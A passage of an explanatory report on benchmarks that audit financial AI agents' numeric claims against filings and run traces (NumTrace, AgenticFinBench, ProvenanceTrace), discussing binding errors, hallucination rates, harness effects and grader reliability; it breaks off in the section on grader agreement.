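Company filings contain so many numbers that finding a model's figure in them is weak evidence that the model reported it correctly. The filings in *NumTrace* contain 810,911 tagged items from 30 companies, about 27,000 per company. A search for Norvane's quarterly earnings of $0.60 per share might also match a dividend or an interest rate.

Searching only the cited row would remove the chance matches but would not catch the Point72 error, because the model cited the row that contains the 256. Rejecting the answer requires knowing which firm filed the report and which other reports belong to the group.

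Sometimes a document omits a rule needed to interpret its numbers. Investment managers with discretion over at least $100 million of certain securities, mostly US-listed shares, report their holdings every quarter on Form 13F. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), managers used to round values to the nearest thousand dollars, but must round to the nearest dollar in any report filed on or after 3 January 2023. This includes corrections to reports for earlier periods, such as early 2022.

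The notes to the SEC's *EDGAR Release 22.4.1* show that the data file's `value` field kept its name when its unit changed from thousands of dollars to dollars. A position worth 5 million dollars therefore appears as 5,000 in a report from November 2022 and as 5,000,000 in one from February 2023. A program that compares the two and doesn't account for the change will calculate a thousandfold increase.

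### A fixed set of filings

Companies and investment managers amend their filings, so agents tested on different days could see different evidence. Zhu and colleagues therefore froze a snapshot of 2,163 documents from EDGAR, the SEC's public database, with dates from late 2022 to mid-2026. They wrote 540 questions about these documents:

- 120 about the financial statements of 30 large US companies, such as their debt or earnings per share
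- 200 about deferred pay that the same companies owe their executives, mostly from tables in proxy statements, the annual documents that disclose executive pay
- 220 about the 13F holdings of 30 investment managers, including 60 about group totals

Software derives the reference answers from the filings using 216 written rules. A programmer who had the rules but not the code got the same result for 443 of 444 sampled values. This shows that the software follows the rules, but not that every rule is the best reading of a filing. An outside authority such as the SEC is the source of 22 rules. The researchers chose the other 194 themselves, and other reasonable choices could change some of the answers.

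The researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model worked through the same four steps:

1. The model writes up to six search queries, and the harness returns the five best-matching passages for each.
2. The model quotes every line whose number it needs.
3. It chooses a scale for each number, such as thousands, and writes any formulas, which the harness calculates.
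4. It writes a short report with a citation after each number.

The models had no other tools and no access to the web. Each answered every question once.

### The five parts of a binding

A checker needs a standard description of what each number refers to, and financial statements already have one. Since 2009 the SEC has required companies to attach machine-readable tags to their figures in a format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). XBRL International, which publishes the standard, defines a fact as a value reported for a concept, such as profit, with details such as the entity, period and unit. For Norvane's annual earnings, the value would be 2.41, the concept would be earnings per share, the entity would be Norvane, the period would be the fiscal year, and the unit would be dollars per share.

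*NumTrace* uses these four parts and adds a fifth, scope. Scope separates one firm's holdings from its group's, and one executive's balance from the company's total. Each part can fail while the digits remain correct, as these answers from the test show:

| Part of the binding | What the agent reported | What the question required |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | GPT-6 Astra gave 256 Take-Two shares, held by one member firm, as the Point72 group's holding | 2,854,645 shares |
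| Concept | Claude Opus 5.5 gave ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within one year, 4,892 million dollars, as all its debt due within one year | 4,955 million dollars, which includes 63 million in bank loans |
| Period | DeepSeek took the part of Microsoft's long-term debt due within a year, 7,832 million dollars, from a first-quarter report and gave it as the figure for the end of fiscal 2026 | 9,227 million dollars |
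| Unit | Claude Opus 5.5 read a JPMorgan pay table in dollars as if it were in thousands, and reported 0.54 million dollars | 542 dollars |
| Scope | Claude Opus 5.5 gave the 23,240,649 Broadcom shares of Jennison Associates, a Prudential subsidiary, as the Prudential group's holding | 28,526,203 shares |

One mistake can break two parts at once. The answers about Point72 and Prudential each have both the wrong entity and the wrong scope.

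Calculating the group totals requires the most knowledge of the form. A manager that shares control of an investment with another large manager identifies that other manager by number in a column headed "Other Managers". The benchmark's software starts with the main filer's own rows, then adds rows from an affiliated firm's report only if this column links them to the main filer or to a manager on the main filer's list.

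Amendments complicate the sum because, according to the SEC, one that corrects an error replaces the original report, while one that adds omitted holdings supplements it. An agent that added up every report on file could therefore count some shares twice, and one that used only the latest report could miss most of the shares.

### Three verdicts on each number

The scorer extracts every number from an agent's report. For each number, it stores the cited passage, the binding the agent stated, the number's binding in that passage, and any calculation. It then gives three verdicts.

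*Value* passes if the digits match the cited number at the rounding the agent used. Scale doesn't matter, so if the agent writes 0.54 million and the source has 542, the value passes and the error counts against the unit instead. For a calculated number, the inputs must match their sources and the arithmetic must be right.

A number passes the *binding* check if it refers to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope claimed in the answer. For a calculation, the scorer compares the inputs with those the question requires and the result with the reference answer.

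*Support* passes if the cited source is an authoritative filing, is still in force, and backs both the number and its binding. One agent reported Coca-Cola's limit on deferred pay as 100%, using a plan document that a later version had replaced. The proxy statement for the relevant year gave 95%.

If an agent reported Norvane's quarterly earnings of $0.60 as its annual earnings, the value check would pass, but the binding check would fail because the period is wrong, and the support check would fail too. If the agent used the annual row but wrote 2.14 instead of 2.41, the value check would fail and the binding check would pass.

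### Calculating the error rate

Zhu and colleagues calculate the rate of "right number, wrong account" errors, here called the wrong-account rate, as follows:

*r* = (1/*N*) × Σ *Vᵢ*(1 − *Bᵢ*)

*N* is the number of scored claims. *Vᵢ* is 1 if claim *i* passes the value check and 0 if it fails, and *Bᵢ* is the same for the binding check. The product *Vᵢ*(1 − *Bᵢ*) is 1 only when a claim passes on value and fails on binding, so the formula gives the fraction of claims with this error. For the 256 shares, the product is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1.

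DeepSeek passed the value check on 95.2% of its 1,568 scored claims and had a wrong-account rate of 14.9%. It therefore passed both the value and binding checks on 80.3% of claims (95.2 − 14.9).

DeepSeek's binding pass rate was 84.6%, so it may seem that the wrong-account rate should be 95.2 − 84.6, or 10.6%. That subtraction goes wrong because some claims fail on value but pass on binding, like the mistyped 2.14. The full breakdown, in percent of scored claims, follows from the published rates:

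| | Binding passes | Binding fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value passes | 80.3 | 14.9 | 95.2 |
| Value fails | 4.3 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| Total | 84.6 | 15.4 | 100.0 |

Subtracting 84.6% from 95.2% gives a result that is 4.3 points too low, because the 84.6% includes the 4.3% of claims with a correct binding but a wrong value. From the two totals alone, a reader could conclude only that the wrong-account rate is between 10.6% and 15.4%. A tester has to keep both verdicts for each claim to get the exact figure.

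A developer who already checks digits against the source may find the share of accepted numbers that are wrong more useful. That share is 15.7% (14.9 / 95.2) for DeepSeek, 6.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 5.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Where the three agents failed

The table gives percentages of scored claims, except in the last row.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
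| Value passes, all claims | 99.0 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Binding passes, financial statements | 98.2 | 99.3 | 92.5 |
| Binding passes, deferred pay | 99.0 | 99.7 | 93.7 |
| Binding passes, all 13F questions | 81.8 | 82.7 | 65.4 |
| Binding passes, one manager's position | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Binding passes, group totals | 48.5 | 41.9 | 43.0 |
| Wrong-account rate, all claims | 6.2 | 5.3 | 14.9 |
| Wrong-account errors as a share of failing claims | 81.8 | 77.2 | 67.5 |

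The agents rarely miscopied a number. Even in the weakest combination, DeepSeek on financial statements, 91.6% of claims passed the value check. Most claims that failed any of the three checks gave the correct number but misstated what it represented.

The errors were concentrated in the group totals, which required the models to combine reports from several firms. When a question asked for one manager's position on the same form, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra always matched the figure to the right account, so they could read the rows. In half of the 172 wrong-account errors on group totals, the model gave one firm's own position as the group's.

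In 24 of the 60 group questions, no other firm's holdings counted in that quarter, so the main filer's own position was the right answer. An agent that ignored affiliates would have been right on 40% of these questions. The agents' pass rates were only slightly higher, at 41.9% to 48.5%. The comparison is rough because these rates count claims, not questions, but it suggests that the agents seldom worked out a group total correctly.

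Without the group questions, the wrong-account rate falls to 2.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 11.3% for DeepSeek. The two stronger models therefore made most of these errors on that one unusual kind of question. DeepSeek also made them often on other kinds, including 76 on questions about a manager's three largest positions, more than it made on group totals.

The unit change in Form 13F caused less trouble. On 40 questions that compared a quarter reported in thousands of dollars with one reported in whole dollars, binding passed for 92.7% of claims by Claude Opus 5.5, 97.8% by GPT-6 Astra and 79.3% by DeepSeek.

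### How much follows from the definitions

The share of failures that count as wrong-account errors depends partly on how Zhu and colleagues distinguished value from binding. For example, they could have counted a number that is off by a factor of a thousand as a wrong value instead. That would probably have changed the share only modestly. They attribute 64% of the wrong-account errors to concept, 13% to period and 12% to entity and scope, which leaves at most about 11% for units if these groups don't overlap.

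The treatment of calculations matters more. The scorer records a wrong concept when an agent copies its inputs and does the arithmetic correctly but gets a result that differs from the reference. One question asked for the three largest positions of Jefferies Financial Group and how each had changed in the last quarter of 2025. DeepSeek correctly subtracted 1.73 million dollars from 245.26 million to get the change in a holding of Alphabet shares, but it left out Jefferies' largest position, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. It had chosen the wrong position without mislabeling the number. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such a claim is a wrong answer but "not always a mislabeled number".

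These cases make up 179 of the 394 wrong-account errors, and about seven in ten of those classed as concept errors. Most "concept" errors are therefore calculations that came out wrong, so the category's 64% share is a poor measure of how often agents confuse one accounting item with another. When the researchers removed these cases, wrong-account errors still made up 72% of the remaining failing claims for Claude Opus 5.5, 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 54% for DeepSeek.

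A wrong binding also doesn't always mislead the user. For one question, an agent reported that Apple's executives could defer up to 50% of their pay. It took the figure from the proxy statement for fiscal 2024 instead of 2022, but the limit was the same in both years. Of the 374 wrong-account errors with a numerical reference answer, the figure matched that answer in 37, so a check against the reference would pass those claims.

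### Missing evidence and difficult questions

Some agents never retrieved the rows they needed. In a separate test with standard queries, six searches that each returned five passages found all the necessary evidence for 57% of the questions, but for only 10% of those about a manager's three largest positions. The agents wrote their own queries, so their coverage may have differed, but an agent that receives only one Point72 firm's report can't add up the figures from three.

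An agent that could not find the total because its evidence was incomplete could have declined to answer instead of presenting a partial figure as complete. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to give 17.4% of the requested values, GPT-6 Astra 17.8%, and DeepSeek only 3.3%. DeepSeek may therefore have made some of its extra errors on questions that the other two left unanswered. The scorer could not assess 36.8% of the numbers that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, compared with 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra, mostly because the cited passage had no reference fact to compare with. For these reasons, Zhu and colleagues do not rank the agents.

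The group results come from only nine groups. Resampling those groups gave a 95% interval of 28.6% to 68.1% for Claude Opus 5.5's binding pass rate and 22.0% to 63.9% for GPT-6 Astra's. The rates are low enough to show a problem, but the intervals are too wide to measure its size precisely.

The questions were also harder than a random sample would be. The rule for selecting investment managers favoured those whose filings contain details that are easy to misread, such as amendments, shared positions and reports from before and after the unit change. The overall rates of 5.3% to 14.9% apply to this mix of questions, and a user who mostly asks about a single company's debt would see fewer such errors.

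In 13 cases, a manager's quarterly report seems to use the wrong unit, judging by the share prices it implies. The reference answer still follows the SEC's rule, so an agent that noticed and corrected the mistake would lose marks for a correct answer. The automatic scorer also made errors, but an expert who checked 360 claims found the same general pattern.

### What other error counts show

Three other studies sorted financial agents' mistakes by cause. In *FinDeepIndicator* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build financial indicators from data they find, annotators labelled the first error in each of 300 failed cases. They attributed 50.1% of the failures to extracting the wrong data, 19.8% to missing fields, 10.2% to the wrong time window, 7.6% to unit conversion and 2.6% to calculation errors.

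*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 190 wrong answers from another set of agent runs. It attributes 76.3% of them to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, 16.8% to a wrong definition, method or interpretation, 4.2% to figures that are not comparable, 1.6% to the wrong period and 1.1% to accounting errors such as faulty arithmetic. A language model assigned these labels in a single pass, and nobody checked them.

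Kim and Huang found a very different distribution of errors when agents queried a financial database. Of 501 errors across eight combinations of model and settings, 43% were in the period, 17% in the data series, 10% in the choice of field (such as year-to-date instead of quarterly) and 7% in the sign.

The share of period errors thus ranges from 1.6% to 43%, but the tasks and error categories differ. One agent studied by Guan and colleagues used a table of Walmart's total pre-tax income instead of its income from continuing operations, and reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9% when it had risen by 65.6%. Researchers could class this error as either wrong evidence or the wrong concept. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on SEC filings, puts the wrong period under numerical errors and the wrong company under misunderstandings of the question, although both are failures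 of binding.

The papers differ less on arithmetic errors. Calculation errors were rare in *FinDeepIndicator* and *FinVerify*, and only about 2% of the scored claims in *NumTrace* failed the value check, which covers both copying and arithmetic. Giving an agent a calculator would therefore remove few of its errors. In another case from *FinVerify*, the agent retrieved both possible denominators for a Caterpillar division's revenue share but divided by the wrong one, reporting 19.1% instead of 17.5%.

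### From filings to API returns

The agents in *NumTrace* searched text rather than calling a market-data API. An API removes some causes of the errors. A request for a specific company and field returns the whole record, so the agent doesn't depend on a text search to find the right passage. The response also usually labels its figures, whereas the harness in *NumTrace* showed 13F holdings without a unit and did not show the models any XBRL tags. Zhu and colleagues have not tested whether tags would have helped.

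Period labels help only if the model interprets them as the provider does. In Kim and Huang's test, accuracy was about 96% for companies whose fiscal year ends in December, but 64.7% on 17 questions about companies whose year ends in March. The returned figures had period labels, but the database and the agent named the year differently. For Marriott Vacations, the agent asked for fiscal year 2020, while the database stored the annual total under the fourth quarter.

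The SEC's own data service has similar pitfalls. *EDGAR Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* describes a function that returns the figure for each company that "most closely fits" a calendar period. An annual figure may cover anywhere from 335 to 395 days, and the start and end dates vary between companies. The SEC warns users about this, but a model given only the calendar-year label may compare two different periods. The service also includes only figures for a whole company. If a user asks about Norvane's European sales and the model substitutes total sales, it makes the same kind of scope error as the agent that reported 256 shares.

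A holdings API that looks up one filer at a time could reproduce the Point72 error. A request for Point72 would return a valid list of one firm's shares without indicating that affiliated firms file separately. The provider could prevent this by returning a group total or listing the affiliates.

The method of scoring value and binding separately can also be used for APIs with little change. The scorer would store the path to a field in the JSON response and the arguments of the call, instead of a passage from a filing. It could then compare the company, period and unit in the answer with those in the trace. For live prices, the binding would also need to include details such as the time of the quote, the exchange, and whether the price is adjusted for share splits.

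The support verdict is harder to transfer to API data because *NumTrace* treats a current filing as the authority, while an API's record is a copy that may be out of date. If the API still returned Norvane's earnings from before the share split, an answer that repeated them would pass on value and binding, so the support verdict would need a source independent of the API.

No experiment has yet given agents the same holdings once as plain text and once as labelled API returns, with all the necessary records in both versions. Such a test would show how many wrong-account errors come from missing labels and how many remain when the evidence is complete. It would need many more than nine groups to measure the difference on group totals.

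## Checking whole answers against the record of the run

The scorer in *NumTrace* can check a number only because the researchers worked out the right one in advance. Many requests to a financial assistant have no single right answer. If a user asks whether Norvane looks like a good investment, two sound answers might each contain 50 factual statements about its price, earnings and competitors, with none in common. A tester can still compare each statement with the trace and then with outside sources.

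The most detailed study of this kind is *AgenticFinBench*, which covers 230 user requests and the answers of 18 combinations of model and harness.

### The two-stage audit

After a preparatory step that splits the answer into claims, the audit has two stages:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each with one value, event, source or mechanism. A claim about a number must name the company, the measure and the value, and keep any unit or period that the answer gives. The model leaves out forecasts, opinions and recommendations.
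2. A second model, the auditor, searches the trace for evidence that supports the whole claim, and labels the claim grounded or ungrounded.
3. The auditor then decides whether the claim is true. It can reuse reliable material from the trace. If that material is missing or contradictory, it searches the web and opens the original sources. The verdict is verified, refuted or unverified.

The auditor can refute a claim only with evidence that contradicts it for the same company and period. If it finds neither contradicting nor confirming evidence, the claim stays unverified.

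Suppose that the trace of an answer about Norvane contains the share price of 48.20 dollars, the annual earnings of 2.41 dollars per share, and nothing else. Four claims in the answer could then have these outcomes:

| Claim in the answer | Support in the trace | Outside evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norvane trades at 20.0 times annual earnings | 48.20 / 2.41 | Does not affect the outcome | Grounded |
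| Norvane earned 2.20 dollars per share the year before | None | The annual report gives 2.20 | Verified but ungrounded |
| One customer accounts for a third of Norvane's sales | None | Norvane does not publish the figure | Unverified |
| Norvane's shares have risen 12% this year | None | Exchange records show a fall of 5% | Hallucinated |

Two real answers show why the audit assesses support and truth separately. One answer said that inflation averaged roughly 3% from 1915 to 1970. Reading notes that the agent had retrieved supported this figure, but it was false, since the book behind the notes gives about 2.5%. In the other answer, GPT-6 Astra correctly explained that the cost of capital includes both lenders' interest and the return that shareholders demand, but the explanation was unsupported because no tool had returned a definition.

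### The requests and the agents

The researchers selected the 230 requests from two collections of user records, one with 14,697 requests and the other with 23,731 interactions. Of these, 189 are in Chinese and 41 in English. They range from asking whether the Nasdaq 100 and QQQ are two different funds to asking for a full valuation of a Chinese food company, and about two thirds require some judgement or research. Only 14 mainly ask for facts or calculations, and the filters removed 950 requests from one batch because their wording depended on the date. The results therefore apply better to long analyses than to quick questions about today's price.

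Each of the 18 configurations combines a model, a harness and a level of reasoning effort. Six models ran on Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, and some of them also ran on other agent programs, including Pi and DSH. The other configurations included Gemini 4 Argon on Google's Gemini CLI and Kimi K3 on its developer's hosted service.

The 18 configurations produced 4,140 answers with 232,698 claims, or about 56 claims per answer. Financial experts agreed with about 92% of the auditor's verdicts they reviewed.

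### Few false claims, many affected answers

Depending on the configuration, between 0.03% and 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, but between 0.9% and 47.0% of answers contained at least one such claim. The difference is mostly a matter of length. If an answer has *n* claims and each has an independent chance *h* of being a hallucination, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If an answer about Norvane makes 50 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A developer who reads "99% of claims are free of hallucinations" might not expect two in five users to get an answer with a false statement.

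The next table compares six configurations. The values in the "If independent" column come from applying the formula to the average number of claims and the rate of hallucinated claims.

| Configuration | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims (%) | Answers with a hallucination (%) | If independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 32.1 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 46.2 | 0.09 | 3.0 | 4 |
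| Kimi K3, hosted service | 72.9 | 0.45 | 22.2 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 126.8 | 0.62 | 41.7 | 55 |
| DuMate, DuMate CLI | 38.7 | 2.38 | 41.7 | 61 |
| Seed-2.1-pro, Trae Work | 49.0 | 2.13 | 47.0 | 65 |

The observed shares of affected answers are lower than the formula predicts because false claims cluster in the same answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi made about 180 false claims in 96 answers, an average of almost two per affected answer. One mistake can produce several false claims. If an agent wrongly takes $41.00 as Norvane's current price, its figures for the company's market value, price-earnings ratio and return this year will all be wrong.

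Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) found signs of such chains in six agents that write research reports (*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*). They linked an earlier error to a later one if it implied the later one or the agent had acted on it. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others arose in the first third of the run. This percentage may not hold for ordinary use, because the researchers picked 100 requests that were especially likely to cause errors and used software to infer the links.

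False claims also cluster partly because requests differ. An agent that finds no data on an obscure company may fill many gaps in that answer and none in the next. Uneven answer length has a similar effect, because a long answer can contain several false claims but counts as only one affected answer.

A configuration that writes longer answers can look worse when results are counted by answer but not when they are counted by claim. The researchers divided Kimi K3's answers into four groups by number of claims. The share of answers with at least one hallucinated or unverified claim rose from 43% in the shortest group to 81% in the longest, while the share of all claims that were hallucinated or unverified stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%. A user who acts on a single answer needs the rate per answer, but the rate per claim allows a fairer comparison between agents whose answers differ in length.

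The highest rates came from DuMate and Seed-2.1-pro, which ran in commercial apps that exposed only part of their traces, so the auditor may not have seen some of the data they used. It would then count a false figure from an unseen tool result as a hallucination instead of a grounded error. Without these two configurations, the highest rates are 0.92% of claims and 41.7% of answers.

The rates also leave out false claims that the trace supports. The auditor refuted 231 of these, compared with roughly 1,270 hallucinated claims. The true number may be higher, because the auditor could reuse evidence from the trace when judging whether a claim the trace supports was true.

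### How false claims changed the ranking

*AgenticFinBench* also scores each answer with a rubric, a list of criteria written for that request and worth 100 points in total. On the rubric alone, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi came first with an average of 95.4 points. The researchers then deducted points for claims that the auditor had refuted, normally 3 for a minor error, 12 for one that weakened an important fact and 25 for one that reversed the main conclusion. Reversing the main conclusion also capped the answer's score at 60.

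DeepSeek on Pi lost 7.58 points and fell to fourth place. GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI lost only 0.27 and rose from fifth to first, with a score of 89.20. The final scores of the top four differ by less than 1.5 points and their confidence intervals overlap, so their exact order is uncertain, but the difference between these two systems' deductions is much clearer.

DeepSeek's answers on Pi contained almost three times as many claims as those of GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI. Longer answers can satisfy more criteria, which may help explain the high rubric score, but they can also contain more mistakes. A grader who checks only whether an answer covers the expected points will reward the extra detail even when some of it is false.

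### True claims that the trace does not support

GPT-6 Astra had the smallest share of answers with hallucinations, at 0.9%, but 14.78% of its claims were true without being supported by the trace. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi had hallucinations in 41.7% of its answers, but only 1.48% of its claims were true without being supported by the trace. A developer choosing between the two would therefore pick a different one depending on which measure they used.

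Many tests only compare an answer with the trace and count any unsupported claim as an error. In *AgenticFinBench*, the share of these unsupported claims that were in fact true ranged from 42.72% for DeepSeek on Pi to 91.45% for GPT-6 Astra, the agent with the lowest hallucination rate.

The remaining flags include unverified claims as well as hallucinations. Of the ungrounded claims that the auditor could confirm or refute, 29.5% were false for DeepSeek on Pi and 0.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A missing source is therefore a much stronger sign of error in claims from DeepSeek on Pi than in those from GPT-6 Astra.

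Zhan and colleagues checked claims only against the record of the run and classed 9.8% to 15.1% of them as fabricated, depending on the agent. Some of the claims classed as fabricated may well have been true, so these percentages are not comparable with the 0.03% to 2.38% in *AgenticFinBench*.

### What the harness changes

Three of the models ran on the same three harnesses, so the researchers can separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of claims that were true but ungrounded, and the second is the percentage of answers with a hallucination.

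| Model | Codex CLI | Pi | DSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.20 / 3.0 | 15.45 / 2.6 | 34.97 / 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.33 / 13.0 | 1.48 / 41.7 | 17.25 / 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17.28 / 13.5 | 12.18 / 10.9 | 46.91 / 21.7 |

All three models made the most true but ungrounded claims on DSH and the fewest on Pi. To compare the effects of harness and model, the researchers subtracted each request's average across the nine combinations of model and harness, which removes differences between requests. The harness accounted for 28.6% of the remaining variation and the model for 8.8%. The rest came from particular combinations of model and harness and from variation between individual answers.

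The harness accounted for only 2.38% of the variation in the overall quality score, and the model for 3.74%. The harness thus had much more influence on whether a claim had a source in the trace than on how good the answer was. Among the harnesses, Pi had the lowest hallucination rate with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 but the highest with DeepSeek, so a developer can't assume that a harness that suits one model will suit another.

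"Harness" covers the instructions, tools and execution settings, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The differences between harnesses may also partly reflect how completely each program records a run. On Codex CLI, 56.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers had no recorded tool call, yet only 8.3% had no grounded claim. Some evidence must have reached the trace without being counted as a tool call. An auditor relying on that count would wrongly conclude that the model had looked nothing up in those cases.

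### Retrieved data and the Pop Mart error

Kimi K3 received the request "Analyze the fundamental of Pop Mart 09992". Pop Mart is a toy company listed in Hong Kong. One tool returned a JPMorgan report from August 2026, which gave the share price as 153.7 Hong Kong dollars, down 18% since the start of the year. Another tool returned a closing price of 155.1 for 21 September.

The two returns are enough to calculate the change by September. A price of 153.7 after a fall of 18% implies a starting price of about 153.7 / 0.82, or 187.4. At 155.1, the shares were therefore down about 17%, but Kimi K3's answer gave a rise of 16.6%.

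The auditor labelled the claim both refuted and ungrounded, the latter because nothing in the trace supported a rise. The same sentence correctly put the shares about 55% below their peak of 337 Hong Kong dollars, so the model had used the recent price correctly in one calculation. A fall of 16.6% would be close to what the data implied, so the model may have dropped a minus sign, but the published excerpts don't show whether it did.

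Answers that used financial data had better support on average. The researchers counted an answer as using such data if the trace recorded access to a financial tool, an API, a code library, an official source or a financial website. After adjustment for configuration and request type, the share of grounded claims was 26.3 percentage points higher in these answers. Among answers with some recorded retrieval, the difference was 8.3 points.

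Much of the larger figure therefore reflects whether the model looked anything up at all. An answer written without retrieval has almost nothing in its trace that could support a claim, so its grounded share is low almost by definition.

Even the 8.3 points may not be an effect of the data. The agents chose when to fetch it, and probably did so more often for requests about a particular company's results than for requests about how a market works. Claims about a company's results are easier to trace to a tool's output than general explanations. Adjusting for eight broad types of request can't remove all such differences. To measure the effect, a tester would have to give the same agents the same requests with the financial tools switched on or off at random.

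The association also concerns support, not truth. Kimi K3 had used two financial sources before it reported a rise in Pop Mart's shares.

### Tracing claims through eight cooperating agents

In a system of several agents, the model that writes the final answer may see only another agent's summary of what the API returned. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested whether software could link the claims in such an answer to the run's logs. The researchers used a system of eight agents that search, collect data, summarise, extract facts, analyse and advise, with a central program to coordinate them. They ran each of 420 requests about investments twice, for 840 runs.

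For each claim, the software uses names and keywords to find the five log entries that match best. It then checks whether the value, unit and scale of any number in the claim agree with those entries, and a language model judges whether an entry supports the claim. The runs produced 23,093 claims, of which 87.4% had support. For 91.3%, at least one of the five entries was relevant enough to count as a supporting source.

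Saxena and colleagues call the other 12.6% of claims hallucinations, but nobody checked whether they were false. Some may have been true, and others may have had support in an entry the search didn't find. The figure is more comparable to the share of ungrounded claims in *AgenticFinBench* than to its share of hallucinations.

The 87.4% is also hard to interpret because the logs contain the agents' reasoning and the text they generated as well as the data they fetched. Suppose one agent invents earnings of 2.90 dollars per share for Norvane and a second agent repeats the figure in its advice. The first agent's text is in the logs, so the software could count it as support for the second agent's claim. *AgenticFinBench* does not count a system's own reasoning or restatements as evidence. A check on cooperating agents needs to apply the same rule to everything one agent passes to another.

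The study is best read as the researchers describe it, as preliminary evidence that the method is feasible. The method ran on thousands of claims, at an average of about 85 seconds per run. A model from Domyn, the researchers' own company, judged whether the claims were supported. The researchers did not compare its judgements with people's, test another method on the same runs or measure how the results depended on the thresholds they chose. Two runs of the same request had nearly the same share of supported claims, but that does not show that the judgements were correct.

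### Whether a true but untraceable number is good enough

The audit in *AgenticFinBench* lowers an answer's score only for refuted claims, so it does not penalise a true claim for lacking a source. This is defensible because the user still receives correct information, and much of it is general knowledge. An agent that had to call a tool before explaining the cost of capital would be slower and more expensive without being more accurate. Averaged over the 18 configurations, about 36% of claims were true but ungrounded on the two simpler levels of request, compared with 15.9% and 13.3% on the two more complex levels.

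The case is weaker for figures, because the reader doesn't know which unsupported figures are true. In the audit, a second agent had to do the research the first had skipped. A firm that wants to rely on such figures has to pay for that research or accept an unknown risk.

The risk also depends on how well the model knows the subject. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) asked three models where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects, and gave them tools to read the files. With the default prompt, the two larger models answered about half of the questions correctly, but the tool results didn't fully support any of their correct answers. Across the three models, accuracy fell from 52% to 24% as the projects became less popular. Popular projects may also differ in size and complexity, and the study didn't involve financial data. Still, a model could plausibly recall Apple's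 past earnings more accurately than a small company's, while presenting both with the same confidence.

Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) argue in *BigFinanceBench* that financial research can support a decision only if another analyst can check its sources, periods, definitions and calculations. They therefore scored agents on each step of 928 research questions as well as on the final answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct final answer 8.7 percentage points more often than Gemini 3 Flash, but scored 2.3 points lower when the steps counted too.

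US advertising rules for investment advisers make a similar distinction. The Federal Register's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) refers to a ban on untrue statements of material fact. According to the law firm Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges Against RIAs for Misleading Conflict of Interest Disclosures*, an adviser must also have a reasonable basis for believing that it can substantiate a material fact if the SEC demands it. If the adviser can't, the SEC presumes that it had no such basis. In InvestmentNews' *Marketing rule ‘represents balance’ in mandate to back up claims*, an SEC official says advisers need not keep a file on every claim in every advertisement.

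The rule covers advertisements, not every answer a model gives, and it doesn't require the evidence to come from the model's run. An adviser could find a source for a correct figure that the model had recalled, then publish it. Without a source, the adviser might be unable to defend the figure even though it is correct.

Whether a claim needs a source in the trace should depend on its type. A definition doesn't need one, but a share price, an annual result or a return over a stated period should have one, because each can change or refer to the wrong period. The claim splitter in *AgenticFinBench* already labels numbers separately from events and mechanisms, so a developer could require sources only for numbers.

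Such a rule can also make an agent less useful. When Elkoussy and Perez told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of grounded answers rose, but most of the increase came from refusals, which pass automatically because they contain no names or numbers to check. A developer who requires a source for every figure should also count how often the agent omits figures that its tools could have supplied.

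## How far the graders can be trusted

Every error rate in these studies comes from a grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer matches the data. A faulty grader changes the rate even if the answers stay the same. Zhu and colleagues saw this while building the scorer for *NumTrace*, which checks numbers against company filings. An early version passed 70.8% of Claude Opus 5.5's claims on binding. The researchers examined 224 failures and found that the scorer had caused 172. For example, it misread periods written in free text and recorded refusals as missing answers. After they fixed 18 kinds of fault, the same answers scored 93.8%.

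That rise of 23 points is more than twice the final gap between the best and worst of the three agents.

### What each kind of grader misses

A string rule compares the text of an answer with a stored value. It takes little compute and always gives the same result on the same text, but a strict rule rejects faithful rounding, such as "about $48" for 48.20 dollars, and a loose one accepts answers with the right digits but the wrong meaning. *NumTrace*'s value check ignores plus and minus signs, so it can pass an answer that reports a rise as a fall. Of the 350 claims it passed that stated the direction of a change, 20 had the wrong direction, and the separate binding check rejected all 20.

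An LLM judge can correctly mark "about $48" as a fair rounding, but it can also miss a changed digit or accept a plausible excuse. Its verdicts depend on the prompt and the model used.

A majority vote removes most mistakes that graders make independently. Suppose three graders choose between two labels and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. If all three misread the same answers, the majority is still wrong in 10% of cases.

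Experts can open the filing and work out what a figure means, but they are slow, so studies have them grade only samples. They also disagree with one another.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

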